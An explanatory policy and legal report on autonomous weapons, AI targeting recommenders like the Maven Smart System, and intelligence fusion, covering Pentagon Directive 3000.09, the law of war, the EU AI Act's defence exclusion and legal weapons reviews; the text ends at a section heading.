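# Human judgment and senior review for autonomous weapons, targeting software and intelligence fusion outside the EU AI Act

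## Weapons, targeting software and the terms for human control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) at several points between noticing something on a battlefield and firing at it. Some software only gathers information into one picture, some proposes what to attack and with what, and some weapons can find and strike a target without human intervention. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the rules come from the law of war, an internal directive of the US Department of Defense, principles adopted by the NATO allies, a political declaration, and individual states' rules for their own forces. Much in these rules depends on what a person still has to decide, which is easiest to see by following a single strike.

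### One strike, from satellite to rocket

OODA Loop describes an exercise held on a summer evening in 2020, in which soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reviewed satellite images in a command post in North Carolina. A computer program had just scanned the same images for targets and suggested a decommissioned tank. The soldiers judged the suggestion correct and confirmed it. The system then sent a firing instruction to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher, and a rocket destroyed the tank.

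An intelligence fusion system is software that combines images and other sensor data from several sources into one picture. A targeting recommender, also called "targeting decision support", is software that proposes a target, or matches a weapon to it, for a person to approve. The weapon system was the launcher and its rocket, and the rocket played no part in choosing the target. That evening, the software determined what the soldiers paid attention to, and the soldiers decided what to hit.

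The same corps went on to develop the best-known American product of this sort, the Maven Smart System, through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) founded in 2017. Palantir is its main software contractor. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) lists the steps that the exercises rehearse. Participants find potential targets, identify and locate them, select those they may lawfully attack, prioritize them, assign them to firing units and fire. The software sends the strike request up the chain of command, which has to approve it.

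Intelligence fusion has grown a great deal since 2020. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. These systems take in drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult separate systems for these, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places, and the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven estimated that gathering the data took up 97 percent of their time. Now computer-vision models label possible targets in live video and draw a yellow box around each. Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, but in practice the software determines where they look first. They can see and reject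 a wrong box, but they may never consider an object the software failed to mark.

Maven also makes recommendations, so "fusion" and "recommending" are better understood as functions than as separate products. Defense One (2026) lists its core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors. This leaves a person to decide whether the detected object is a target, which option to take, and whether to attack at all.

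A person at one of those points may decide very little. A Palantir representative described to Janes, the defence publisher, an automated strike in which the pilot would only need to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot could refuse, but would presumably have seen little of the evidence behind the target, and somebody else would have made the real judgment earlier, if anyone did.

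The weapon can also choose the target. The Israeli Harpy drone, which is decades old, can loiter over an area for up to nine hours, detect radar emissions that match a library it carries, and attack their source. A person decides to launch it and chooses the region, but which radar it hits, and when, depends on which radars switch on while it is overhead.

These systems are no longer experimental. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, which is roughly one every 86 seconds. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defense officials put the number of distinct targets at more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said more than 100,000 personnel were using the system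 by September 2026. The 18th Airborne Corps had earlier matched the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, while the older cell had used more than 2,000. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope for firing units that can make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. That would be one every 3.6 seconds, though many people would presumably share them.

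### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

States have never agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon. The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023.

Under the directive's glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. The definition therefore covers a fairly simple device that picks its own target, but not a missile that steers itself, however well, towards a ship that an officer picked. The weapon doesn't need to use machine learning, the technique behind most present-day AI. The Harpy, for example, qualifies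 with conventional software.

Some autonomous weapons have an operator who can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive's term for these is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". They are still autonomous weapons because they can select and engage targets without further input.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense allows such a weapon to track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. "Fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the operator after launch, can also qualify.

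If the operator does nothing, a supervised weapon still attacks, while a semi-autonomous one does not because it has no target. This is a quick way to tell them apart.

The same hardware can fall on either side of that line, depending on how its users set it up. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator supervising. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator has to make the final decision to engage. That would make it a semi-autonomous weapon in use, even if it could do more without that restriction. By contrast, Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone, in 2025 as able to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved.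 Weapons between these two are harder to classify, and the classification matters because it determines how much review an American weapon needs.

The directive has no separate category for fusion systems and recommenders. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that draws boxes on a map and ranks strike options is covered only when those functions are part of a weapon. This is slightly odd, since the program may have more influence than the missile over who gets attacked.

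### "In the loop", "on the loop" and human judgment

Journalists, academics and many officers use a different vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the two sets of terms.

| Directive 3000.09 | Common phrase | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects the target or specific target group |
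| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop the attack |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon beforehand |

Just Security is right to call the match rough. Many people take "in the loop" to mean that somebody approves each shot, but one operator's selection of a target group can cover several shots.

The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop" or require a human in the loop, but senior American officers have publicly misstated this. In 2021, an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said existing policy required him to have a human authorise the engagement, and a four-star general described a similar requirement as "well within our current policies" when the target was a person. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected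 both in 2022, when the 2012 text was still in force. The 2023 text is the same on this point.

The 2022 article went further, asserting that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. That no longer holds for military doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how its forces choose targets. The document is not public, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on it. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisages a move to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper had made much the same promise in a March 2026 post, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), saying that humans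 will always make the final decision on what to shoot. These assurances about practice may well be accurate, but the directive contains no rule to that effect.

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Judgment is a wider idea than control, which ordinarily means steering the weapon, approving the shot or calling it off. Judgment can come much earlier. The Congressional Research Service explains it as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces will employ the weapon, which doesn't require manual control. A commander who sends a Harpy over a stretch of desert, knowing that only enemy air-defence radars operate there, has arguably exercised judgment about every radar it might hit, but has no control over which one it hits. Many states and campaigners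 prefer a rival standard, "meaningful human control", which has no single agreed definition. Supporters of the two standards disagree partly about cases like this.

### What the law of war asks of the people involved

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to every attack in an armed conflict, whatever software helped to prepare it. Part of it is treaty law and part is custom, which also binds states that have not joined a given treaty. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rules on precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as possible,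 and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

All of these duties fall on people and on the states or armed groups they fight for. Commanders answer for unlawful attacks they order. They can also answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. A program cannot take over any of this responsibility.

A 2019 strike illustrates the duty to verify a target after software detects it and before anyone fires. During the American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military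 rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review that it opened after NPR's investigation. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, calls this an AI-powered attack, which is a fair description of how the vehicle was noticed. On this account the detection was correct, because there was a vehicle. Detecting it could not establish whether the men inside were fighters, which is a question of distinction. The people who planned and ordered the attack had a duty to verify that before the helicopters fired.

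The software in the public demonstrations is even further from assessing proportionality. It compares aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, which have no bearing on whether the expected deaths of people nearby would be excessive. Somebody has to make that assessment separately.

### Which rules bind whom

The instruments differ considerably in how binding they are. The US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states a year later, but no court enforces the declaration. Directive 3000.09 is an order within one government department and may soon change because the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. No revised text was publicly known by early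 December 2026, so the January 2023 version is the one to use.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Legally binding? | Which systems it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those who supply or use AI in the EU, public bodies included | Yes | None of the three while their use is exclusively military, defence or national security |
| Law of war | States, armed groups and the individuals who fight for them | Yes | All three, through the attacks they serve |
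| Political Declaration | States that endorse it | No | All three, where they use AI |
| NATO principles | NATO and its member states | No | All three, where they use AI |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and its components | Within the department only | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; fusion software and recommenders only as part of such a weapon |
| National rules | A state's own ministries and forces, sometimes its suppliers | Varies by state and by rule | Varies |

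## Deciding whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act's military exclusion is easy to apply to a munition but harder to apply to fusion software, since an army, a border agency and a police force may all want the same product. Article 2(3) of the Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) contains the exclusion, and Recital 24 explains how to read it. Recitals are numbered explanations that come before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they cannot create duties by themselves.

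Both passages still read as they did in 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, rewrote paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13, none of which concerns defence. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to paragraph 3. The amendments also postponed many of the Act's duties, which affects the border and police cases below.

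### The test, step by step

Whether the Act applies depends first on a system's purpose. The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, the exclusion can cover a private company working for an intelligence agency. It does not cover everything a defence company does, so a munitions maker that screens job applicants with AI has the same obligations under the Act as any other employer that does so.

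Because of the word "exclusively", a system that a company markets for both military and civilian purposes is under the Act, and the company has to make it comply. An army can still use the system for military purposes, and that use stays outside the Act. The same applies to a civilian product that an army buys off the shelf. A military system comes under the Act once somebody uses it for policing, humanitarian work or another civilian purpose, even temporarily.

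Read alone, the last sentence of recital 24 could mean that the Act stops applying to a civilian product altogether once an army adopts it, which would free the supplier of its duties to every civilian customer. The words "in so far" in Article 2(3) support a narrower reading, under which the Act excludes only the army's use.

If the exclusion does not cover everything, duties under the Act depend on who supplies the system and who uses it. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Public authorities can be either, and a provider outside the EU that sells into it has the same duties as one inside. The provider has the main responsibility for compliance when a product has both military and civilian customers, but a user who puts a purely military product to civilian use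 takes on that responsibility. A separate exclusion covers research and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The last step concerns systems that nobody has marketed or put into service in the EU. The Act ordinarily applies to foreign providers and deployers if somebody uses their system's output in the EU. Suppose an American headquarters runs a targeting recommender on American servers and sends the target list to a European ally. Article 2(3) keeps this outside the Act as long as the list is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the ally passes the list to its police for a criminal investigation, the exclusion no longer covers every use of the list.

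### Why the EU left defence out

Recital 24 gives different reasons for excluding defence and national security. For defence, it cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. It also cites the treaty's separate chapter on defence policy, under which governments decide mostly by unanimity. The AI Act rests instead on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection. The recital also calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security, it adds the agencies' operational needs and the national rules that already apply to them.

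The appeal to international law is convincing for the decision to attack, but less so for the way a company builds the software. States have duties to review new weapons, but the law of war contains nothing like the Act's detailed requirements for training data, technical documentation and automatic logs. A defence ministry that wants those requirements has to write them into its own rules or contracts.

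### The argument over "national security"

Most of the criticism concerns national security, the vaguest of the three purposes. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on the retention of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice defined it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The Court has held that national security does not cover road safety or the organisation of the courts.

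Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues against the exclusion in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). The EU Court of Justice has long interpreted security exceptions strictly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it held that EU law applies when a state imposes security obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers, and that only purely governmental activity falls outside it. Article 2(3) of the AI Act ignores this distinction and treats public and private entities alike. The Court's interpretation of the treaties ranks above the Act, so a future ruling could narrow the exclusion.

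In another 2020 case, *Privacy International*, the Court ruled that a national measure "cannot render EU law inapplicable" just because it aims to protect national security. The European Commission quotes this ruling in its explanation of Article 2(3), so it apparently does not regard a government's label as final.

The Act covers public security, which the police protect, but the Court defines it in much the same terms as national security. It separates the two by how serious and specific the threat is. A threat to national security is grave and either present or foreseeable, while public security covers the general and permanent risk of disorder and crime. A company can hardly know which kind of threat its customer will face in three years. Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, fear that governments will use this vagueness to deploy intrusive systems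 in areas such as border management. Verfassungsblog points to the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent for governments invoking national security too broadly.

Defenders of the exclusion can reply that Article 4(2) makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, that the Court accepts that states define their essential security interests, and that the EU's legislature was free to decide how far its new law should go. The last point is good but incomplete, because the communications-privacy law in the 2020 cases also had a security exclusion and the Court read it narrowly. However, Article 2(3) is more explicit about private entities. To narrow it, the Court would probably have to find that the treaties themselves require EU law to apply.

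This dispute has little effect on weapons, because attacking an enemy's forces is a military purpose under any definition. It matters more for fusion software used by an intelligence service, or by a border force that claims to be protecting national security.

### Five cases

| System | Under the Act? | Who owes what |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous munition for armed forces | No | Nobody owes anything |
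| Targeting recommender sold only to armies | No | Nobody owes anything |
| Fusion software for an army and a border agency | Yes, except the army's military use | The provider makes the product comply and the agency has a deployer's duties |
| Military system on loan to the police | Yes, for the police use | The police ensure compliance, possibly as the new provider |
| General-purpose model with civilian users, inside a military tool | The model is, the tool is not | The model's developer keeps its duties |

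The munition is the simplest case because the exclusion covers its maker, the ministry that buys it and the unit that launches it. The Act's human oversight requirement for high-risk systems will therefore apply to some software that ranks job applicants, but not to a weapon that selects people to attack.

A targeting recommender built for armies also falls outside the Act, whether or not a person approves each target. Human involvement is important in the American classification of weapons, but it does not affect the Act's scope. For civilian products, Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that the draft behind the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk.

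Marketing can change whether the Act applies, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider puts in its instructions, technical documentation, sales material and promotional statements. A company with only military customers considerably weakens its claim to fall outside the Act if its brochure also recommends the product to police forces.

Fusion software for both an army and a border agency is dual-use, so its provider has to make it comply with the Act. The work required depends largely on whether the system is high-risk. High-risk uses include detecting, recognising or identifying people in migration, asylum and border control, except when checking travel documents (recital 60, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Software that picks out people in drone video along a border would be high-risk, while software that only merges weather reports with road closures probably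 would not.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before selling it. The agency must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. As a public body, it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. The army has none of these duties for its military use. The European Commission says the Act covers the activities of Frontex, the EU's border agency. If Frontex is the customer, the European Data Protection Supervisor is the supervising authority.

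Most of these duties are not yet in force. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists border management and law enforcement among the uses whose high-risk obligations start on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Most of the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

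A Verfassungsblog article predicts that companies with both military and civilian customers will have to develop two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That seems too strong, since a company can sell the compliant version to everybody. A separate military version could still make sense where the Act's requirements conflict with secrecy or the army's needs, and the exclusion would cover that version if the company kept it for military customers only. According to the same article, building a separate product just to avoid the Act would probably not be profitable.

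People are most likely to misjudge whether the Act applies when an army lends a system to the police. Suppose the system is a face-matching drone system that officers want to use to look for a suspect at a festival. Recital 24 makes whoever uses the system for the new purpose responsible for compliance, and the European Commission adds that the user must verify compliance beforehand. The Act would still apply if soldiers operated the system, because its definition of law enforcement includes work on behalf of the police.

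The search would also fall under the Act's ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification, meaning live recognition of people at a distance, in publicly accessible places. The Act makes exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing specific threats such as terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, national law has to allow the use, and a judge or an independent authority ordinarily has to approve it in advance. Unless the search met these conditions, the officers could not use the system at the festival, even if the army had tested it thoroughly.

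For other police uses, the force may acquire the duties of a provider. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The police would then need technical documentation, some of it possibly secret, for a system they did not build. The amendments that the European Union published in July 2026 require the original provider to help by sharing documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. It is also doubtful whether the duty applies to a manufacturer whose own sale was outside the Act. A police force should probably secure the documents by contract before it borrows a system.

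Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems" used for defence but does not mention models, although the research exclusions elsewhere in Article 2 name both. A developer that offers a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, in the EU therefore keeps its duties for it even if an army is among the customers. The developer has to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, also have to evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

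Neither the company that builds the military tool nor the army has any obligations under the Act for that tool. The model developer's evaluations may reveal much about the model in general, but the Act gives no EU authority the right to examine how the finished tool ranks targets.

It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model that a developer builds for one army and never offers to civilians. Taken literally, the exclusion for military systems does not cover it. But Article 2(3) also says that the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, and the reasons in recital 24 for excluding military systems apply equally to such a model. A court would most likely find that the Act does not apply.

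### The European Defence Fund's condition on autonomous weapons

The EU has a rule about autonomous weapons, but it only limits what the European Defence Fund can support. The fund supports joint research and development by organisations from several countries, with a budget of about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) bars the fund from supporting products and technologies that international law prohibits. It also bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons that give people no possibility of "meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets in strikes against humans. The one exception is for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

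Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls this regulation the first binding EU act to address autonomy in weapons explicitly. The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, published the paper.

The bar applies only if a weapon lacks the *possibility* of meaningful human control, so a weapon with an optional setting for human approval might pass even if its users could switch that setting off. The bar also covers only strikes against humans, so a weapon that attacks equipment, such as the radar-hunting Harpy drone, could arguably qualify for funding, although a radar may well have a crew. The regulation does not define "meaningful human control", so applicants and the Commission have to work out what it requires. A government that wants a weapon the fund cannot support can still pay for it from its own budget.

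The bar on prohibited products may eventually matter more. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* reproduces the original proposal's reasoning that eligibility should follow developments in international law. If states agreed a treaty against some autonomous weapons, the fund would have to stop supporting those weapons once the treaty applied, even if the regulation were not amended.

Enforcement begins with an ethics self-assessment by the applicants, which the Commission screens with the help of independent experts before it signs a funding agreement. Proposals that raise serious issues can go to a fuller assessment, and the Commission must reject unacceptable ones. ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups opposed to the arms trade, calls the self-assessments a box-ticking exercise and complains of a lack of transparency. It says several members of the European Parliament and the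 European Ombudsman share its concern about transparency. ENAAT also finds it suspicious that the EU excluded no company from the fund's 2021 call under its general financial rules. That is weak evidence about enforcement of the weapons bar, because it concerns a different check and companies may not have applied with projects they expected to fail. The complaint about transparency is stronger, since outsiders cannot judge how the Commission interprets "meaningful human control" if they cannot see its assessments.

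This wording of Article 10(6) was in force on 23 December 2025. The package in the European Parliament's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry* (2025) also amends the fund's regulation, so an applicant should check the current text.

### Other European law on defence AI

Data protection law can apply to software that the AI Act excludes. The EU's data protection rules also exclude national security, but Verfassungsblog argues that the Court reads this exclusion as covering only authorities acting by themselves. If an intelligence service's fusion system uses personal data that internet providers or the police collected, data protection law would still apply to that processing. Foreign military data about people outside the EU would usually not raise this issue.

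The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, has a differently worded exclusion. According to the text on the legislation site Springlex (2024), the Act excludes products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" and products specifically designed to process classified information. Because the exclusion depends on why the manufacturer made the product, an ordinary commercial server stays under the Cyber Resilience Act when an army buys it, even though the AI Act does not apply to the targeting software the army runs on it.

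Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets states depart from the treaty to protect essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. A European Union regulation on firearms restates the Court's view that a state cannot simply invoke those interests and must show that the departure is necessary.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its own AI treaty in 2024, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations. According to Verfassungsblog, even the national security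 exemption is hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state, has no general exclusion for national security.

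## Legal weapons reviews and the Political Declaration

The EU left weapons to international law, which provides for a legal weapons review before they reach the troops. In this review, a state determines whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that more than 170 states have joined.

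### Who has to carry out a review

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This includes weapons bought abroad, and the buyer can't simply rely on the seller's review, since the two states may have joined different treaties. The protocol does not say who should carry out the review or how. States do not have to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely check them.

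The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. The Pentagon still requires legal reviews under its own rules, and makes a review one of the conditions for senior approval of an autonomous weapon. Steene and Jenks (2023) write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the Pentagon sets out its steps for complying with the law in Directive 2311.01, on its law of war programme. Shawn Steene advises the Pentagon on autonomous weapons policy, and Chris Jenks advises the US Army's top lawyer on the law of war.

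Some lawyers argue that every state must review its weapons, because it cannot obey the bans on unlawful weapons without checking what it buys. Such checks are sensible, but a ban on using a weapon does not obviously create a duty to follow a particular procedure beforehand. Türkiye rejected the idea in September 2026, during UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to a UN transcript, it said that each state conducts reviews "in accordance with its own obligations", and that its agreement to the text under discussion did not make the contents customary law. The dispute has little effect on whether American weapons are reviewed, because a Pentagon directive requires it. But the Pentagon can rewrite that directive, while a party to the protocol would have to leave the treaty to end its obligation.

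The drafting in those talks shows how wording could weaken the duty. A UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a list of elements for a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, lists legal reviews among the things states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations", which makes a treaty duty sound voluntary. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that reviews are already a legal obligation for many states, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) made the same point. By the last day of the talks, the paragraph on reviews used "must", but Türkiye said it understood even this to cover only each state's existing obligations.

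### What a reviewer asks

A weapon is a device that kills, injures or damages. Lawyers usually read "means of warfare" more widely, to include equipment through which forces use a weapon, such as its launcher and sensors. A method is a way of fighting, so an old weapon may need a new review if an army plans to use it in a new way. The questions are roughly these:

1. Does a treaty or customary rule ban this kind of weapon? Anti-personnel mines fail here for states that have joined the mine ban treaty.
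2. Would it cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering? This rule protects enemy fighters, and the answer usually depends on the warhead, which software does not change.
3. Is it indiscriminate by nature? A weapon fails if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.
4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment? The protocol prohibits this.
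5. Can people use it in keeping with distinction, proportionality and precautions, in the conditions for which the state wants it?

Autonomy matters mainly for the third and fifth questions. The December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law of war requires. It also repeats an old clause that keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". States disagree about whether that clause can make a weapon unlawful when no other rule does.

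No treaty bans the radar-hunting Harpy drone, for example, and its explosive warhead injures people in much the same way as other warheads. The fifth question is harder because the radar of a civilian ship or an airport might resemble a military one, and a ship could easily sail into the area while the drone loiters. A reviewer would want to know which radar signals are in the drone's library, how often it confuses one radar with another, and whether its users can call it off. The reviewer might then approve it with conditions, such as shorter flights or no use near shipping lanes.

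Such an approval does not make any particular attack lawful. The commander who launches the drone still has to judge whether the civilian harm expected from that attack is excessive.

### Evidence when the software keeps changing

A reviewer can test a sample of rifle bullets and assume that the rest will behave the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) contrasts a bullet's predictable path with the unpredictability of autonomous weapons, which worries the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The behaviour of a weapon that recognises targets by machine learning depends partly on the images it was trained on and how closely the battlefield resembles them. For example, a model that identifies tanks reliably in a desert may perform badly in a town with many tractors.

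The reviewer therefore needs test evidence as well as a specification. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for states to ensure that the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. In practice, the reviewer would ask for a description of the training and test data, and for error rates by type of object and by conditions such as weather and terrain. An average error rate is not enough, because a weapon with a low average could still mistake many ambulances for armoured vehicles.

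The conditions of use are also evidence, because each limit on use reduces the range of situations that the tests have to cover. The December draft suggested limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. A programme office with limited test results can therefore ask for a narrow approval, which is probably better than overstating the results to support a broad one.

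None of this helps if the state has no right to the data. A note by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, describes procurement as the phase in which states conduct legal reviews and specify how people will interact with the system (posted on the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2026). If a lawyer first asks for the training data after the contract is signed, the supplier may regard it as a trade secret.

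The ICRC also wanted the UN text to require traceability and explainability, so that people could follow how a weapon reached a result and understand why. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version, adopted in September, omits both terms, along with predictability and reliability. The group's chair said the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. The omission has a limited effect on weapons reviews, because a reviewer still has to predict what a weapon will do to answer the fifth question.

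Updates raise a further problem, because a review covers only the version the reviewer saw. The December draft asked states to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Training the weapon to recognise another kind of vehicle would clearly meet that threshold, and a new menu layout would not. Retraining is harder to classify, because a few hundred new images could improve overall accuracy but make the weapon worse at recognising ambulances, without any change to the code. The programme office and its lawyers would do well to agree beforehand on what triggers a new review, such as a new target type, sensor or region, or a worse result on a fixed set of tests.

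The draft also said that a weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. If a weapon kept learning in the field, it would differ from the version the lawyers had approved.

### Does a targeting recommender need a review?

Article 36 does not mention software, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about a program that proposes targets without attacking anything.

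The argument against a review is that the program does not itself injure anyone. It produces a ranked list, and the test of whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering cannot sensibly be applied to a list. A person decides whether to act on the list, and the law of war already regulates that decision. If everything that informs an attack were a means of warfare, armies would have to review maps and binoculars, which would leave their lawyers less time to review missiles. The UN draft is consistent with this view because it covers only systems that can identify, select *and* engage a target.

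However, a recommender can influence the choice of target much more than binoculars do. The pilot in the Palantir representative's example adds little to what the software and its operators have already decided. National practice also varies. A 2005 Australian defence instruction listed "targeting devices" among the weapons that need review.

The word "method" gives a better argument for a review, because it covers how an army uses the program. A unit that checks ten proposals a day may have time to verify each one, but with the same software it could hardly do so at the thousand decisions an hour that some US Army leaders hope for. Whether forces can take the required precautions at that speed is a question about a new method of warfare, and somebody should answer it before the first attack. Individual commanders are badly placed to answer it. If the software wrongly marks one vehicle in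 fifty as military, each commander may see only one mistake, while a reviewer with the test results could see the pattern.

So the case for reviewing a recommender is fairly strong when it proposes particular targets for attack, and strongest when the people approving them see little other evidence. The case is weak for a fusion system that only puts sensor data on one screen. Many products do both, and a review could then cover the recommending function and the procedure around it. A state can require such reviews as a matter of policy, however Article 36 is interpreted.

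### The Political Declaration's ten measures

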